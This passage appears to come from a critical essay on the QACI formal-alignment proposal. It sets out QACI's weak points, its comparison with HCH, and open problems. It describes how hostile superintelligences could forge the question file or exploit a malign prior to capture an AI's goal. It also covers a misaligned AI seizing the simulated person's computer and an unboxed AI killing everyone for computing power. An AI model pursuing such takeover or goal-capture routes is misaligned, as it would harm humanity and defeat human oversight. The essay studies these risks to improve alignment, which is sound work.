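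QACI gives "extrapolated" a definite meaning, as having more weeks, better notes and the results of calculations. It does much less to make the result "coherent", because Yudkowsky had humanity's wishes in mind, while QACI relies on one person, who would have to choose to take everyone else into account. Ritsuko expects a reasonable person to ask for a world where people can keep reflecting on their values, rather than one that makes everyone watch the most popular television show of 2023. But the formula doesn't enforce this, and carado points out that QACI would maximise diamonds if the people in the interval wanted that.

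*Coherent extrapolated dreaming* raises the more basic objection that CEV lacks a theory of what kind of thing can become wise. One of its thought experiments asks what it would mean to extrapolate a robot vacuum cleaner toward wisdom. QACI avoids that puzzle by starting with a human, but the post also asks what kind of environment wisdom needs, and that question is harder to avoid. The person in QACI relives the same week over and over, keeping only what fits in a file. A mathematician might get a lot done that way, but it seems a much worse way to learn what other people need, unless the person uses the early weeks to design a better process and hands the question over to it.

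## Where QACI could fail, and the replies

Most published objections to QACI come from Leake's list of open problems and comments under forum posts. Little has appeared since 2024. *The formal goal is a pointer*, from April 2024, defends the plan but concedes that QACI has "lots of problems" and leaves the others for later posts.

### Finding the wrong file

The formula first has to find the question file among all the universes a computer could run. *QACI the problem of blob location* distinguishes naive mistakes from adversarial ones. In a naive mistake, the right bits turn up somewhere by chance, and putting a new question there produces garbage. Leake hopes such mistakes will act like noise and have little effect on the average over all locations. That is plausible, but the formula makes the shares of the valid answers under each hypothesis add up to 1, so a chance location with one barely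 detectable valid answer counts as much as an equally weighted location with a clear one.

Adversarial mistakes are worse because someone causes them deliberately. An alien superintelligence, or an AI built later on Earth, could fill the space it controls with copies of the question file, make them as easy to find as possible, and supply answers that serve its own goal. The possible adversaries Leake considers include AIs that QACI itself might produce.

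A forger can change the AI's choice with a false copy whose description is only a few bits shorter than the true location's. In the earlier example, the true location took 20 bits to describe and the false copy took 23, so the AI chose action A. If the false copy takes only 17 bits, the weights become 1/9 for the true location and 8/9 for the copy, and the choice flips.

| Length of the false copy's description | Simplicity weight | Total for A | Total for B |
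|---|---|---|---|
| 23 bits | Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| 17 bits | Ordinary | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 17 bits | Steeper | 0.11 | 0.99 |

The steeper weight made the choice safer before, but now it makes the choice worse because it magnifies any advantage, including a forger's.

### The malign prior

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that a forgery could be simpler to describe than the real thing, and Mark Xu sets out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The Solomonoff prior is an idealised simplicity prior. It covers every program that outputs a string of symbols, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

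Some very short programs compute whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere bases important decisions on this prior. They could then write an exact copy of the data the decision-maker has seen so far in a conspicuous place, followed by whatever continuation suits them. A program that runs their universe and reads from that place may be shorter than one that runs ours and reads from an ordinary hard drive on an ordinary planet. If so, the decision-maker will mostly expect the continuation those beings chose.

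Researchers disagree about whether this would work. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* says that the argument never made sense to its writer. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is also sceptical and still has "many reservations", but it concedes that the prior ignores the fact that whoever uses it is running on a computer inside some universe, and that a mistake like that may well be exploitable. Reproducing our history in enough detail might also take far more resources than forgers could spare. But QACI would be an unusually tempting target, since a successful forger would set the goal of a superintelligence.

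### How well the defences work

The observation blobs, μ₁ and μ₂, force a forger to copy much more than the question file. This should defeat accidents and ignorant forgers, but it may not defeat a civilisation that simulates Earth's history, or one that uses quantum randomness to produce every possible file, each in its own branch. Leake lists the second possibility as an open problem and would like someone who knows more physics to look at it. The length of the random file gives less protection here than one might expect. If a quantum process generated it, the real file also exists in only a tiny fraction of branches, so it is as rare as a forgery generated in the same way.

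Leake and Persson also intend the preference for the nearest moment in time to stop attackers from capturing the location with their own files. But the rule only compares snapshots in which the same two programs, f and g, can read the file. A forger can avoid the comparison by writing the file in a simpler format that uses a different pair of programs.

Weight still declines with time. Say the developers create the question file an hour after μ₁, and a forger on Earth acts a billion years later. If computing steps keep pace with time, the forger's file is about nine trillion times as many steps from μ₁ as the real one. Weight falls with the square of that ratio, a penalty of about 86 bits. This would be overwhelming in the toy example, but picking out one laptop's memory from the elementary particles of a universe could take far more than 20 bits, and the forger only needs a file that can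 be picked out with 86 fewer bits to make up for the delay. Leake and Persson don't estimate these lengths. A forger in another universe, who makes all three files, can avoid the delay by spacing them an hour apart.

The running-time penalty protects against forgery less than it seems to. It penalizes programs that generate a file through long computation instead of finding it in the world, but a forger can benefit from it by making the forged file quick to read.

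The signature protects the answer. A normal digital signature depends on a secret key, but this one has none, so anyone who can compute the hash function H can sign. A valid signature therefore shows that someone saw the question and computed H, but not who. QACI requires that the AI be unable to compute H, but this prevents only that AI from signing. If the developers meet the requirement by restricting the AI to ordinary computers, that protection may end as soon as the AI builds a successor that can use a quantum computer.

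In Leake's dialogue, the character Misato points out that any AI launched after the question could fill the future with its own answers. Ritsuko again replies that QACI should take the nearest match. This is more convincing for the answer than for the question, because the person replies within a week, so a forger must either be at least as quick or produce an answer that is much easier to read. Leake also suggests replacing the hash with a formal requirement that f and g be agents trying to find the file in the intended way. That would bring back the problem of recognising agents, which QACI was designed to avoid.

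As a last resort, Leake hopes that the person will use the hypothetical weeks to devise a decision theory that makes forgers harmless. Threat-resistant bargaining between the scoring functions might also help. However, the person's ideas count only in proportion to the weight of the true location. If forgers hold 8/9 of the weight, the real person's answer gets only the remaining ninth, however good it is. The defences look adequate against accidents, but nobody has shown that they work against an intelligent opponent.

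Leake returned to this problem in 2024 in *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, which calls malignancy in the prior "a strong crux" of designing a goal and considers two fixes without much enthusiasm. An AI could prepare for the worst hypothesis it can't rule out, but it might then do nothing forever, since some hypothesis will always make action look bad. It could also combine hypotheses by multiplying instead of adding, which would redistribute the forgers' influence without removing it.

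Leake's own idea is to replace the model of the user as a program with a prior over the user's beliefs, including roughly how many bits of information they contain and how quickly they change. The user could narrow this down with formal claims, such as being 90 per cent sure of repeating a text exactly when asked to. The hypotheses would no longer include programs that compute universes, so they would contain no forgers. But Leake describes the mathematics as "mostly pseudomath" and worries that weighting rules of inference by their simplicity would reintroduce programs in another form. The post applies the idea to a chatbot, whereas QACI would still have to search through physics for a file, and it is unclear how it could do that without a prior over universes.

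### What happens in the altered week

Even with the right file, the formula has to determine what the world would have been like if the file had held something else. *Why are counterfactuals elusive* points out that there may be many physical ways to make such a change, and that sometimes none of them matches what a person had in mind. For instance, a program might rewrite the bits on the disk and leave random characters on the screen. When a critic raised the general problem, Leake replied that the formula might define the altered world wrongly but would not leave it undefined. This is true, but the person in that world could still be looking at random characters. The critic preferred to keep several definitions and track the uncertainty between them.

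The question's length is fixed, because the formula swaps one file for another of the same size. This is a mild restriction, since reading time limits what one version of the person can learn from another much more than file size does. A gigabyte holds about 170 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads about 840,000 words in a week, or half of one per cent of the file.

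People also make mistakes. One commenter imagined a coffee cup landing on the keyboard and typing something that the AI takes for mathematics. The formula's check on answers and the networks of queries should deal with most independent accidents. If three versions each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, all three fail about once in a million times. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the person holds some disastrous belief about ethics, the risk stays at 1 per cent however many versions there are, because they would all share it. Strange ideas could also spread through the network as versions pass notes to each other. Leake's only answer was that this seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

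Somebody else could launch a misaligned superintelligence during the altered week, and it could take over the computer and sign an answer in the person's place. Leake puts this last on the list of open problems, and Misato admits that she hadn't thought of it. If the risk were one in 10,000 per week and independent each time, a chain of 1,000 weeks would have about a 10 per cent chance of failing, and a chain of 52,000 weeks would almost certainly fail. Redundancy offers little protection, since an AI that can take over one version's computer can take over the others. The developers could lower the risk by creating the question file years before the launch, when nobody is close to superintelligence. Nothing in the formula seems to rule this out, although the person would have to know the scheme by then.

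A harmful answer could also be what the person wants. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* asked whether QACI would have worked with Mao Zedong or Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and charitable donor convicted of fraud. The post's author was 60 per cent confident that nearly everyone would reach the same values if they were rational enough, but conceded that otherwise this was "a huge problem". The author added that the likely candidates are alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic. The commenter replied that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before his downfall.

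In the same exchange, the commenter was uneasy even about an AI maximising the commenter's own extrapolated wishes, because someone holding "keys to the universe" may not have the values they had in ordinary life. The commenter wanted researchers to design a social process that most people could trust and then point the AI at it. QACI allows this but doesn't require it.

### The comparison with HCH

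One commenter called QACI "a minor variation on the HCH type ideas". HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is Christiano's scheme in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. *The Pointers Problem* describes HCH as an abstract model of an amplified human, which a training method called iterated amplification is meant to approximate.

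The resemblance is obvious inside the interval, where QACI also divides a huge task among many short-lived versions of one person. Most of the differences are outside the interval. QACI fixes the person at a time before the AI's launch, and it needs only one real question file. The commenter saw this file as a single training example, but Leake replied that it serves as coordinates for locating the person and doesn't teach the AI how they behave. An AI could learn that in other ways, such as by studying the person directly.

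The objections to the human part of HCH apply to QACI almost unchanged. Failures accumulate along the chain, odd ideas spread, and every insight has to pass through notes that a newcomer can absorb within days. One commenter compared the chain to a serial processor with a sharp bottleneck between steps. Another doubted that one person could solve alignment even with unlimited simulated time. A defender replied that this should be enough time if a human-level mind can solve the problem at all, but that condition was much of what the commenter doubted.

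QACI also faces an ethical objection, because an AI that simulates the person in detail may create and discard enormous numbers of people. Leake suggested storing them or recomputing them later and, as the user, would probably accept those deaths for a better chance of saving the world. An AI that predicts the answers without detailed simulation would avoid much of the problem. QACI inherits HCH's difficulties and adds the problem of the forgers. "Minor variation" is a fair description of how the person reasons, but it leaves out the need to find that person through physics.

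### Guessing the answer and pursuing it

*To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning* argues that, because of chaos, tiny differences grow until they change everything, so no computer inside the universe could rerun history and arrive at one exact person. The reply in the comments was again that the AI only needs good guesses, which it can keep improving. The critic accepted that QACI doesn't fail in the way the post had supposed, but still denied that anyone could recover the past in full detail.

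Chaos may still affect the content of the answer. If a trivial event in the first week could change the goal that emerges after 1,000 weeks, even an excellent AI could only give a spread of guesses. So the plan needs the person's conclusions to be fairly stable.

QACI also needs the AI to avoid disaster while its guesses are poor. Leake has suggested that an AI unsure of its goal would be careful, because whatever the person chooses, they probably dislike damage. Another commenter feared that such an AI would be so careful that it never did anything. *The formal goal is a pointer* proposes adapting the "Hippocratic principle", roughly a rule against actions that the user would expect to do harm. This principle is hard to state without referring to the user's beliefs and values, which QACI tries not to model directly.

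All this assumes an AI that pursues the formula. Leake and Persson simply posit one, a program that takes a scoring function and returns an action with a high expected score. In the dialogue, Leake adds that the AI's only goal should be a high score for its output, and that its developers must box it, leaving the output as its only useful way to affect the world. Without the box, an AI whose only goal was a better answer to a mathematical problem might kill everyone to get more computing power.

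Orthogonal has published no algorithm, training method or box that would meet these requirements. Under the policy on hazardous information, Leake asks people with ideas to get in touch privately, so outsiders have nothing to check. *The formal goal is a pointer* supports the approach but says its author had "no idea" how Leake planned to train the AI. The 2024 post on priors still assumes a "magical inner-aligned" oracle that finds high-scoring answers and optimises for nothing else. The lack of a method for building such a system is the largest gap in the plan. Critics can at least examine the formula for locating a file and suggest repairs.

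### One action and no feedback

Leake's AI acts once and halts, so it has no further inputs to tamper with. This avoids a familiar problem, in which an AI told to make its future observations look like a nice world tampers with its own inputs.

*The control problem: unsolved or unsolvable* prompted the opposite complaint, that keeping an AI's effects on the outside world aligned requires feedback loops to detect and correct errors. Leake replied that formal alignment doesn't work this way, and that a one-shot AI has no such loop. Leake added that a powerful aligned agent would make sure that the state of the world depended on its deliberate decisions.

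The single action would probably launch a second AI, which could observe the world and adjust. *One-shot AI delegating embedded agency and decision theory* adds that the second AI could gather computing power to work on the same question, whose correct answer would not have changed. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* mentions a simpler option, in which the AI decides to run itself again with different inputs.

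This answers the objection for practical errors, since the second AI can notice that a machine has failed and repair it. But it can't discover from experience that the formula found a forger's file, because by its own standard the forger's answer is the right one. The people who might notice have no role in the process. One commenter asked whether the AI could aim for a decent chance of saving the world instead of the highest possible score, partly in case the target was wrong. That might make some mistakes less harmful, but an AI given a forger's goal would still pursue it.

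### Easier test problems

The commenter who suggested diamonds as an easier test also proposed corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) and symbol grounding (connecting symbols to the things they stand for). They also wanted a plan that degrades gracefully, so that developers could increase an AI's capabilities gradually and stop once it was strong enough to end the immediate danger. A commenter on Leake's dialogue similarly objected that QACI demands so much of the AI that the AI probably has to be strongly superintelligent before QACI works at all.

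The formula now scores actions instead of whole worlds, so Orthogonal hopes weaker systems can give readable advice. A weak system might return a textbook from the future, and a somewhat stronger one might explain how to build a corrigible AI. People can read advice before they follow it, which is an advantage over running a command, but they would have to judge it on its merits, as they would advice from any other AI.

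Orthogonal replies that diamonds are harder to define than data. That is a fair reason to skip diamonds, but it doesn't rule out testing the search for files. Leake explains that search using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. *QACI the problem of blob location* suggests that experiments might be possible "to some extent". Someone could hide a random string in a small grid, run every short program that might read it, and see whether most of the weight falls on the right place. They could then add decoys and measure how few bits a forger has to save. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.
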